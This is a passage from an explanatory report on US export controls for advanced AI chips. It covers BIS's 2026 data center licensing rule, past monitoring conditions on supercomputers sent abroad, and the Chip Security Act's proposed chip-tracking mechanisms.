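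Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media, are exempt. BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat as advanced AI models. But chips that run a recommender system one week can often train a language model the next, so an operator relying on the exemption would have to know how its customer is using them. It could not learn this from the chips' location.

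### From 12 million TPP to a number of chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and the multiplication largely offsets this advantage.

Nvidia's fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers because the chip processes them twice as fast. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. That also works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

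It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The calculations below use Nvidia's published peak speeds without the gains from skipping zeros (sparsity), which BIS does not count.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million | Equivalent equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 servers with eight chips each |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 42 servers with eight chips each |
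| B300, in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 60–86 | About one rack of 72 chips |

The range for Rubin reflects Nvidia's two peak speeds, a lower one for training models and a higher one for running them. At either speed, the threshold is now roughly one rack of Nvidia's newest equipment. Developers use far more than that to train the largest models. Meta, for example, used up to 16,000 H100s for its biggest Llama 3 model in 2024. But one rack can run a large model for many users or train a smaller one. A threshold well below the largest training clusters is consistent with BIS's aim of covering both the training and running of advanced models.

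The threshold applies to the computing power that the Chinese customers receive. A data center with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company stays below it, while one with 1,000 that rents 800 to a Chinese company exceeds it. An operator with several customers from D:5 countries would be wise to add up the computing power they all receive.

An operator with several sites may also have to add up their computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they can pool computing power, share work and copy data as if they were one facility. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Frankfurt and another 400 in Amsterdam. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, but if they are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the license requirement applies. Morrison Foerster suggests that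 operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power serving these customers from the rest.

### New customers and old servers

The data center requirement can apply long after delivery. Suppose a Dutch operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The operator would then need a US license, even though the chips have not moved. The change would appear immediately in its contracts and bills.

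Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could be more serious than a fine for an operator that needs a new generation of chips every few years.

The deadline gives BIS an unusual chance to impose conditions on servers already installed in Europe. Normally it can do so only when an owner buys, moves or transfers a server. Now the operator of a German data center with large Chinese customers may need a license for servers that have been in place for years, and BIS could require location or inventory reports as a condition of the license. An operator can avoid such conditions by reducing its Chinese business below the threshold before the deadline.

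BIS's authority over older data centers is open to dispute. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a good argument that renting out computing power was lawful when they began. The opinions protect operators much less if they continue after the deadline, because BIS has now changed the regulation itself.

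### American companies in the five countries

In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive advanced AI chips without a license. An American cloud company can keep expanding a data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian, German or Japanese competitor there has to apply to BIS for a license for every purchase that an existing license or exception doesn't cover.

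This exclusion is available only if the parties meet reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the US-headquartered companies file the reports monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, and this will often be the seller. The two accounts agree when an American company moves its own servers from Singapore to Malaysia, because the company is then both the reexporter and the recipient.

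BIS's summary mentions only "certain reporting requirements" and does not list what a report must contain. Whatever the requirements are, sellers can report only what they know. A seller knows what it delivered, to whom and when, but unless it also maintains the server, it may not know a year later whether the machine is still there or switched on. Monthly reports from sellers would therefore record deliveries better than they record which servers are in use.

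The exclusion also shows that BIS can impose a continuing duty without issuing a license, by making the duty a condition of not needing one. BIS could do the same in Germany or Japan, but it would first have to require a license there and then exempt companies that report.

### No general duty to report a server's location

The November rule requires companies to know more about their customers. In its summary, BIS calls for "robust due diligence" by data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in Macau or D:5 countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centers serving companies from these countries must identify their end users. The summary does not list electronic location verification or a regular inventory of servers among the new duties.

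BIS could still require either as a condition of an individual license. It will review applications under the data center requirement case by case, so an operator in Frankfurt and one in Singapore might receive different terms, depending on their customers and how much BIS trusts them.

BIS will accept comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to include the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. BIS will receive the comments and administer the licenses, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Companies may therefore find it harder than usual to tell whom they need to persuade.

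## What have US license conditions demanded of computers abroad?

The published summary of the November rule gives little idea of what BIS might demand in an individual license. Past conditions on US sales of powerful computers abroad are a better guide. Since the 1980s, they have ranged from a promise not to resell a machine to an agreement that American staff would stay in the building and watch it.

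### What BIS can add to a license

A license covers the items, users and uses that the applicant described, unless BIS narrows it with a condition. *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers license applications, allows the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any application and recommend conditions. BIS then asks the applicant to accept them. A buyer can refuse the conditions, but will then probably not get the servers.

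The licensee, usually the exporter, is responsible for every condition except those directed at someone else. Suppose an American manufacturer gets a license to ship 100 servers to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, on condition that the data center reports its inventory every six months. The manufacturer must inform the data center of the condition in writing, and BIS can require the manufacturer to get a signed acknowledgment. The data center is then responsible for the reports.

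Without such a condition, BIS would learn little about where in Malaysia the servers were. If the buyer's address changes within the same country, nobody needs a new license or has to notify BIS. BIS also generally stopped using many standard conditions in December 2014, according to its *Standard License Condition FAQs*, because the EAR already imposed the same limits, such as the ban on reexport without permission. A condition in a recent license is therefore more likely to add to the buyer's duties.

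Breaking a condition violates the EAR and carries the same maximum fines and prison terms as other violations. BIS can also suspend or revoke the license without notice. Since licenses generally run for four years, a data center that receives its servers in stages could lose all remaining deliveries. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day BIS issued it, so even the servers already delivered would never have had a valid license.

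Conditions also lapse when the goods no longer need a license. If BIS dropped the license requirement for Malaysia, the data center in Kuala Lumpur could stop sending its reports, although the servers would remain subject to the EAR. Relaxing the controls could therefore end tracking that relies on license conditions, even for servers licensed years earlier.

### The Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a December 1986 article in *The Christian Science Monitor*, reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours. It could also help design nuclear weapons. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union.

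The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without warning. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, the two governments tentatively agreed on safeguards. They kept the details secret, but people close to the talks widely believed that Washington had given up both demands.

India also had to settle for a smaller machine in its October 1987 deal, a one-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. NCMRWF, India's national center for medium-range weather forecasting, inaugurated the computer on March 25, 1989.

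Americans still seem to have kept a close watch on the machine. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it was under direct US security until 1994. A report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV says that Cray used to "sit and guard the machine" to check for misuse. The two accounts leave it unclear whether the guards answered to the US government or only to the manufacturer. Either arrangement could fit the 1986 agreement, because guarding a computer doesn't require operating it.

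In 1992 the Times of India reported that Indian aeronautical engineers had tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away under the restrictions. Auerbach (1993) writes in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that the Indian press blamed "American highhandedness", while Cray officials cited the episode as evidence that the safeguards worked.

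A second Cray never reached India. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered the $10 million machine and Cray built it, but US officials spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up waiting in December 1992, and Cray used the computer to test spare parts at its factory in Wisconsin.

By then India had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and that universities in Canada, Britain and Germany had bought Params. Cray's director of international trade affairs complained that the US government had "essentially created competition". Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, thought the policy had worked because it had made it harder for India to get a computer it could use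 to develop bombs.

The comparison of raw power probably makes the Param look better than it was. An engineer who had helped adapt the Indian weather center's programs to it told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since gone to work for Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param project disputed his account. Still, India had a usable alternative within a few years, which gave it a reason to reject conditions it disliked.

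### Guards, logs and program inspections

The terms for India became part of a broader system. In June 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers of supercomputers, agreed on safeguards for sales to countries that raised security or proliferation concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists constant monitoring by security personnel, inspection of programs, audits of the computer's activity, and limits on who could use the machine and for what. The two governments promised to consult each other before each such export, so a buyer couldn't easily avoid the terms by switching suppliers.

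BIS turned these safeguards into a standard document, the security safeguard plan, which the buyer had to sign. The version in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, archived in 2008, covers almost everything a regulator could want to know about a computer. The buyer agreed to:

- use the computer only for purposes that BIS had approved, and neither upgrade it nor transfer it to anyone else without permission;
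- have security staff monitor it around the clock, approve its users, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the terms;
- keep logs of its use for at least two years;
- let US officials inspect the site at short notice, analyze the programs and compare the logs with the license.

The plan also barred remote access unless BIS authorized it. BIS's guidance for license applicants from the same period required exporters to identify every remote user, along with each user's location and planned level of access.

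BIS required most commercial buyers only to sign a promise about how they would use the computer, and it kept the full set of conditions for riskier customers and computers. Even under the full set, the usage logs stayed at the data center until a US official asked for them, and the computer did not have to send anything to Washington.

In one case the US government did receive regular reports. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee in China, told the trade publication The Next Platform that he became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman" for a large IBM machine at China's weather service. The US government required an American citizen to check the machine's logs. For each program run, the logs recorded the file name and running time, among other things. Every three months Christidis sorted the programs into categories and sent a report to IBM's office in Washington, which passed it on to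 the government.

He knew that file names were weak evidence. "It's not like they are naming the files NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe," he said. He could judge them because he worked with the weather scientists and knew what their programs did, and he never found anything suspicious. An inspector reading the logs of a data center with thousands of unrelated customers would have a much harder task.

The EAR still included the security safeguard plan requirement in August 2026, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs rules. BIS would therefore not need a new law to ask an AI data center for usage logs if the center's servers needed a license.

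### 104 checks on 390 computers

In 1996 the United States stopped requiring licenses for most midrange supercomputers bound for civilian users. The following year it emerged that several had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and one to a military user in China. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 1998 by ordering the Commerce Department to check, after delivery, every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to any of about 50 countries of concern. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the measure of computing power that the export rules then used.

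The order covered both licensed computers and those that had not needed a license, so it is the closest precedent for a general legal mandate to locate computers. But Congress gave the duty to the Commerce Department and did not require foreign owners to report anything.

Commerce had completed 104 of the first year's 390 required checks, or 27 percent, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

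| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Fourteen other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

The gap was mostly due to China, which allowed no checks on the 105 computers shipped before it reached an arrangement with the United States in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later but without the Chinese certificate that the arrangement required. *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Johnson, 2000), notes that even for computers that qualified, China insisted that its own ministries carry out the checks and allowed none after a computer's first six months in the country. Commerce had checked about half of the computers outside China.

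The inspectors usually traveled in pairs, for two or three weeks at a time. They noted each computer's serial number and address and asked whether anyone had upgraded it or could use it remotely. Under Commerce's guidelines, they were also to look at the security around the machine. Too little security was a problem, but so was security that seemed "overly strict for a commercial facility", because it might mean the real user was a military laboratory.

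All 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its license or license exception. In another check, which was still open, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The 104 results do not show that diversion was rare, because Commerce had checked almost no computers in China, by far the largest destination, and an official who finds a computer where it should be cannot tell how it was used before the visit.

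Johnson made the same point to the senators. The checks helped detect and deter physical diversion, but they did not verify how the computers were used, which Energy Department officials considered easy to conceal. Experts could examine a computer's internal data, but doing so was costly and intrusive. Johnson also found that the government made only limited efforts to monitor license conditions. Commerce officials regarded the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporters' responsibility.

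Commerce complained that the checks took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce had no analysis showing when that would happen. Commerce's worry was reasonable, though, because a fixed threshold covers more machines every year. The president had raised the licensing thresholds several times by 2000.

GAO's later *Export Controls* (2004) found that a company with an unfavorable check might face more scrutiny but could still get licenses. A House select committee on China had meanwhile looked for better ways to check how buyers used the computers, and its report, published on GovInfo, lists "tagging" as one possibility.

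### Data centers approved in advance

In 2007 BIS created validated end user status, which spares a company from needing a separate license for each shipment. It first applied to companies in China. eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* reports that the companies agreed to let US officials review their records and visit their sites. But GAO found that the United States had no agreement with China on such visits, so it was unclear whether officials could make them.

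BIS created a version for data centers in 2024, a few months before the AI Diffusion Rule. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. US officials may also review the site. Of the published terms for AI servers, these come closest to showing where the servers are.

These conditions still leave gaps. If a server disappeared the day after a report, the next report might be almost six months away. An operator involved in smuggling could also keep the missing server on the list. BIS would then depend on its on-site reviews, and a dishonest operator might prepare for those with dummy servers, like the ones prosecutors allege were used in the Super Micro case.

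*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, raises a related concern about the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. BIS would have relied heavily on each buyer to state how much of its allowance it had used. A buyer that had used it all could have asked another company to order more chips, and the seller would probably not have noticed.

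A validated end user accepts reporting duties in return for easier access to chips, but most data centers in Germany or Japan already have that access.

### 35,000 chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* sets a limit equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, but doesn't make clear whether the companies share that limit or each have their own. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the limit was 35,000 for each company, or 70,000 in all. Each company's 35,000 chips would fill almost 500 racks of 72.

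The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still undecided when it announced the approvals. It also promised that BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", which could mean anything from a quarterly spreadsheet to an hourly electronic check.

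The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the mandate vague and urges the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators can plan for them. Publication would also help other governments, such as those of Malaysia and Poland, which cannot now find out what the United States asked of the Gulf companies and so cannot judge whether their own companies might face the same terms.

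Some of the demands were political. Fudan University reports that the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. BIS would not normally obtain such commitments through a license.

### H200s for China

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell some AI chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit.

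The policy has several conditions:

- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the supplier sells of it to American customers.
- The buyer may not put the chips to military use.
- The buyer must check its own customers, so that it does not give unauthorized users remote access.

The laboratory confirms that a chip performs within the limits, and the seller can work out the cap from its sales records. Both checks happen by the time of sale, so they cannot help BIS follow a chip after delivery. To enforce the ban on military use, BIS has to rely mainly on what the buyer says about itself and its customers. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Fudan University cites, objected that BIS could hardly verify where the chips went or who used them.

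A location requirement would not solve this problem, because these chips are supposed to be in China. A signal that placed one in Shanghai would not show whether a bank or a weapons designer was using it.

### The draft rule of March 2026

On March 5, 2026, Bloomberg and other news organizations reported that BIS was drafting a rule whose requirements would depend on the size of the order. Eight days later, the White House budget office, which coordinates the review of new rules, listed the draft as withdrawn on its website. BIS never published the text.

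Fudan University's article is a useful summary of the press reports, but it mixes them with its own predictions about how BIS would apply the rule, so the table separates the two.

| Size of order, in GB300 chips or equivalent | What the press reported | What Fudan University expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1,000 | Simplified treatment | Detailed customer checks, and possibly tracking of where the chips were and whether they were running |
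| More than about 1,000 | US approval before the buyer could seek a license | Disclosure of the data center's customers and AI models; US inspections of servers and operating logs |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and investment in American AI | Disclosure of "core sensitive information" |

Each GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so an order of 1,000 comes to 60 million, more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders. An order of 200,000 comes to 12 billion, about 15 times what the rule would have allowed most countries in total through 2027. Few companies would have reached the top level. Fudan University cites as an example Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s.

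The draft rule would have required licenses worldwide, so BIS could have attached conditions even to servers bound for Germany or Japan. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, agreed that such a rule could limit the spread of the technology but criticized the worldwide license requirement as "overly broad". He worried that the administration wanted to use the requirement as leverage in negotiations with allies.

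There is much less evidence for Fudan University's expectation about tracking than for the three size levels. It assumes location checks from the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed, and none of the press accounts that the article summarizes mentions these checks. The White House may not have supported even the reported parts. One official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and another called it "a very, very early set of ideas".

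### Has any license required continuous electronic tracking?

No published US license condition for computers abroad is known to have required location checks based on signal delay. Avellar and Grunewald classify these checks as "novel", meaning that nobody currently uses them to verify compliance with export controls. In the earlier cases, the United States got its information from people who watched, visited or wrote reports.

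| Case | Location | Users and use | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray in New Delhi | Guards at the site | Guards checked for misuse | Constant watch until 1994 |
| Full security safeguard plan | Inspections at short notice | Logs and program inspections | Round-the-clock monitoring by the buyer; BIS approval for transfers and upgrades |
| Checks under the 1998 defense act | Visit and serial number | Questions about use and remote access | Usually a single visit |
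| Data Center Validated End User | Inventory logs and possible site reviews | Vetting before approval | Reports twice a year |
| G42 and Humain | Unpublished | Unpublished | "Ongoing" monitoring, method unpublished |
| H200 sales to China | No known reports after delivery | Ban on military use; buyer checks its customers | No known reports after delivery |

The supercomputer plans were in some ways more intrusive than a location signal would be, since US officials could examine the computers' programs. But the plans applied to a small number of very expensive machines, and a supplier could afford to station an employee beside each one. With hundreds of thousands of AI chips in thousands of data centers, BIS would need either far more inspectors or a method that works without them. Of the cases described here, only the Gulf approvals might already involve such a method, and only BIS and the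 companies know whether they do.

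## What would the Chip Security Act require of chips in allied countries?

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could bind a German or Japanese company that needs no license for its AI servers, which a license condition cannot do. The bill's March and June 2026 versions call for a safeguard against diversion on every covered chip exported, reexported or transferred "to or within a foreign country", whether or not a license is required.

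As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. On December 8, congressional negotiators released a defense bill that includes tracking requirements, but the House and Senate have not yet held final votes on it.

### From the May 2025 bill to the defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced it in the House a few days later. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it went abroad.

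The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026. The blogger Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have a year to act instead of 180 days, and it would no longer have to require location verification. It could accept any "chip security mechanism", a term that includes on-site inspections, if the mechanism reliably showed whether a chip had gone to a "destination of concern". Commerce would have to require such a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

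In late June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the measure as an amendment to the House defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) closely follows the March wording of the main duty, with one significant change. Commerce would have to require the mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that it would write itself. Commerce could therefore adopt light rules by first recommending them.

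Supporters wanted the measure in the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July, lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures, which Beijing called a threat to global supply chains. The last approval came on December 3, the day of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott was the only lawmaker who still had to agree.

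### The negotiated bill of December 8

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the negotiated text came from two bills, one it reported on June 16 and one the House passed on July 22. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers forests and water projects. Few members of Congress are likely to vote against a bill that large over a clause on chips.

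The US defense bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the provision as "new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

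These accounts show that the bill includes a tracking duty, but not which of the June clauses the negotiators kept. McGuire said the negotiators had softened another of the three measures, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, so they may well have changed this one too.

| Version | Main duty | Deadline for the main duty |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Location verification on covered chips before they go abroad | 180 days after enactment |
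| House committee, March 2026 | A mechanism that shows whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | One year |
| Huizenga amendment, June 2026 | The same, so far as Commerce's own recommendations support it | One year |
| Negotiated defense bill, December 2026 | Businesses must track their chips, according to Reuters | Not reported |

The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The president would then have to sign it. Until that happens, no company in Europe or Asia has any duty under the Chip Security Act.

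### Which servers the June amendment would cover

The June amendment is the best available guide to how such a law could work abroad, but the final provision may differ on any of the points below.

A German cloud company can currently buy a server from Taiwan without a license and does not have to report to BIS. Under the June amendment, the shipment from Taiwan would be a reexport, so the server would need a chip security mechanism. The same would apply to a server going to Osaka or Seoul.

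A server already installed in Frankfurt would not need a mechanism as long as it stayed with the same user in Germany. If that user moved it to its own data center in Poland or sold it to another German firm, someone would have to retrofit the server with a mechanism or arrange inspections for it.

The amendment requires the product to be "secured" but does not say who must secure it. It leaves Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" the rule should cover. Nvidia could build a software check into its products, but only the data center's operator could let an inspector in.

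The amendment excludes several kinds of product, including ordinary central processors, most network switches, and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. It also exempts companies that manufacture chips but do not design them, so TSMC would have no duties for the Nvidia chips it makes. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so an American company could run the same server in Virginia without a chip security mechanism.

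### Inspections, attestations or pings

The amendment lists three kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved destination;
- periodic attestations, in which a company confirms that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place times a chip's reply to estimate how far away it could be.

Commerce could also accept other mechanisms, or combinations of them, if they showed "with significant confidence" that a chip had not been diverted. As Rehman points out, Commerce would decide which of these a company had to use. A data center in Munich might not be allowed to choose an annual inspection over a software check.

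Attestations would probably be the easiest option for chip owners, but the amendment offers them mainly to American companies. To use them, a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary must keep continuous control of the chips and handle their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could also accept attestations from other companies it considers reliable, but the continuous control condition mentions only American companies, so it is unclear what a German or Japanese company would have to prove. Amazon might be able to sign a statement for its Frankfurt data center while a German competitor in the same city had to admit auditors.

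The amendment does not specify who would carry out inspections. Commerce could accept a private auditor, which might avoid some of the problems of sending US officials to Germany. The phrase "approved destination" is also hard to apply to sales to Germany, because nobody has to approve the destination.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case support this concern. But surprise inspections would be hard to arrange in a country whose government must first agree to the visit. Commerce would have to rely on private auditors or negotiate standing permission with the host government.

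The amendment targets diversion, so it does not require any of the mechanisms to show whether a server is running. A ping-based check could still reveal this, since a chip that is switched off cannot reply. Commerce's final rule could require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but it would have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. An operator that shut down a row of servers for a month might still have to explain why.

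### Rules that vary by country and company

The amendment allows Commerce to require different mechanisms "by geographical region and by party", based on the risk of diversion, US national security and foreign policy. For example, Commerce could require an annual statement from a well-known cloud company in Japan and frequent electronic checks from a new one in Malaysia. Companies might therefore get easier rules if their government is on good terms with Washington, and stricter ones if it is in a trade dispute with the US.

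This flexibility probably would not let Commerce exempt a whole country. The main duty covers "any" covered product that goes abroad, and the clause on variation only allows the mechanisms to differ. Commerce could still argue that it may require nothing where its own report recommends nothing. That argument would be stronger under the June wording than the March wording.

The proposed regulations would also have to explain how the rules can apply in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep certain data inside the country (data localization laws). Commerce would have to provide "flexibility" if these laws call for a different approach. For instance, it could let a German company that cannot legally send certain information abroad keep the records in Germany, but the company would still have to prove that its chips remain in the country.

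A separate clause lets Commerce waive any of the requirements, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce would have to find that:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with US national security interests;
- existing export control powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that escape the requirements and are available in sufficient volume.

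It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. A waiver would require all three findings, and all of them concern American interests. A complaint from the German government that the checks infringed German sovereignty would not be enough.

### A US record of chips and their users

The enforcement clause of the June amendment may affect owners abroad more than any other part. Under it, Commerce could keep a record of "the location and current end-user" of each covered product. This is much more than Commerce would need to establish that a chip is not in China, since it would be enough to know that a server is somewhere in Western Europe.

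To maintain the record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a covered product's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export, or in its "physical security" or "oversight". The clause does not mention owners or users, but companies that run their own data centers are usually in charge of physical security there, so Commerce could argue that the clause covers such companies.

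Commerce could also verify the ownership and location of any covered product that "has been exported". The amendment sets no starting date for this power, so it could extend to servers that reached Frankfurt years before the law. Commerce would not have to use these powers. It could keep no central record and ask for reports only when a check failed, in which case BIS would not have a list of, for example, a Japanese cloud company's equipment.

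Congress last used a defense bill to order checks on exported computers in the 1990s, and Commerce completed 27 percent of the first year's visits. The June amendment would let Commerce assign much more of this work to companies.

Breaking the new rules would carry the same penalties as other export control violations. The amendment also applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review. A European company that considered its tracking duties unreasonable would therefore be unlikely to get a US court to change them.

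### Kill switches and geofencing

Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that hidden ways into a chip and kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. An ally that did not object to tracking might still worry about kill switches and geofencing, because the United States could use them to shut down computers that the ally's hospitals or ministries depended on.

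Under the June amendment, the section may not be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, or anything else that might hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. It also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware.

Under these clauses, Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered it to demand kill switches. But the amendment does not expressly forbid Commerce to demand them under some other power, and it leaves the department's existing enforcement authority intact. An allied government that wanted a firm assurance against such demands would need either a prohibition in the final law or a promise from the US administration.

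### Up to a year for the first rules

All the deadlines in the June amendment run from the day the bill becomes law. The table shows the dates that would apply if the president signed it on December 31, 2026, and the negotiators kept the June schedule.

| Time after enactment | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | December 31, 2026 | Commerce begins to assess possible mechanisms |
| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Commerce reports its recommendations to Congress |
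| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Commerce publishes proposed rules |
| One year | December 31, 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule and begins to require mechanisms |
| Two years | December 31, 2028 | Commerce reports on possible improvements, and repeats this each year for three more years |
| Up to two years after each of these assessments | As late as December 2033 | Commerce may require the improved mechanisms |

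Commerce would have only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to read comments from chip companies, data centers and probably many foreign governments. Companies might then have no time to adapt, because the requirement and the final rule have the same deadline.

Rehman considers the deadlines far too long, given how fast AI is developing, but notes that they are upper limits and that Commerce could act sooner. Until the requirement begins, servers can reach their users without a mechanism, and those servers might not need one until someone moves or sells them.

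The first mechanisms must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If engineers in 2027 developed a much better way to locate chips, Commerce would probably have to leave it for the later round of improvements.

### The lobbying over the bill

Supporters of the bill want to protect the American lead in AI chips. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which asked Congress in June for five measures in the defense bill, lists smuggling as one of the ways China is catching up. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Alexandria Paolozzi Moore, FDD Action's head of government relations, warned that such weaknesses would "hand Beijing the very capabilities it needs" if Congress left them alone (FDD Action, 2026).

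According to American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, a supporters' letter asked Congress to keep three bills, including the Chip Security Act, in the final defense bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* makes a similar request and quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on denying advanced computing to adversaries. The plan also recommended exploring location verification for AI chips. Quoting it was an effective way to appeal to Republicans who might otherwise have seen the bill as an attack on an American company.

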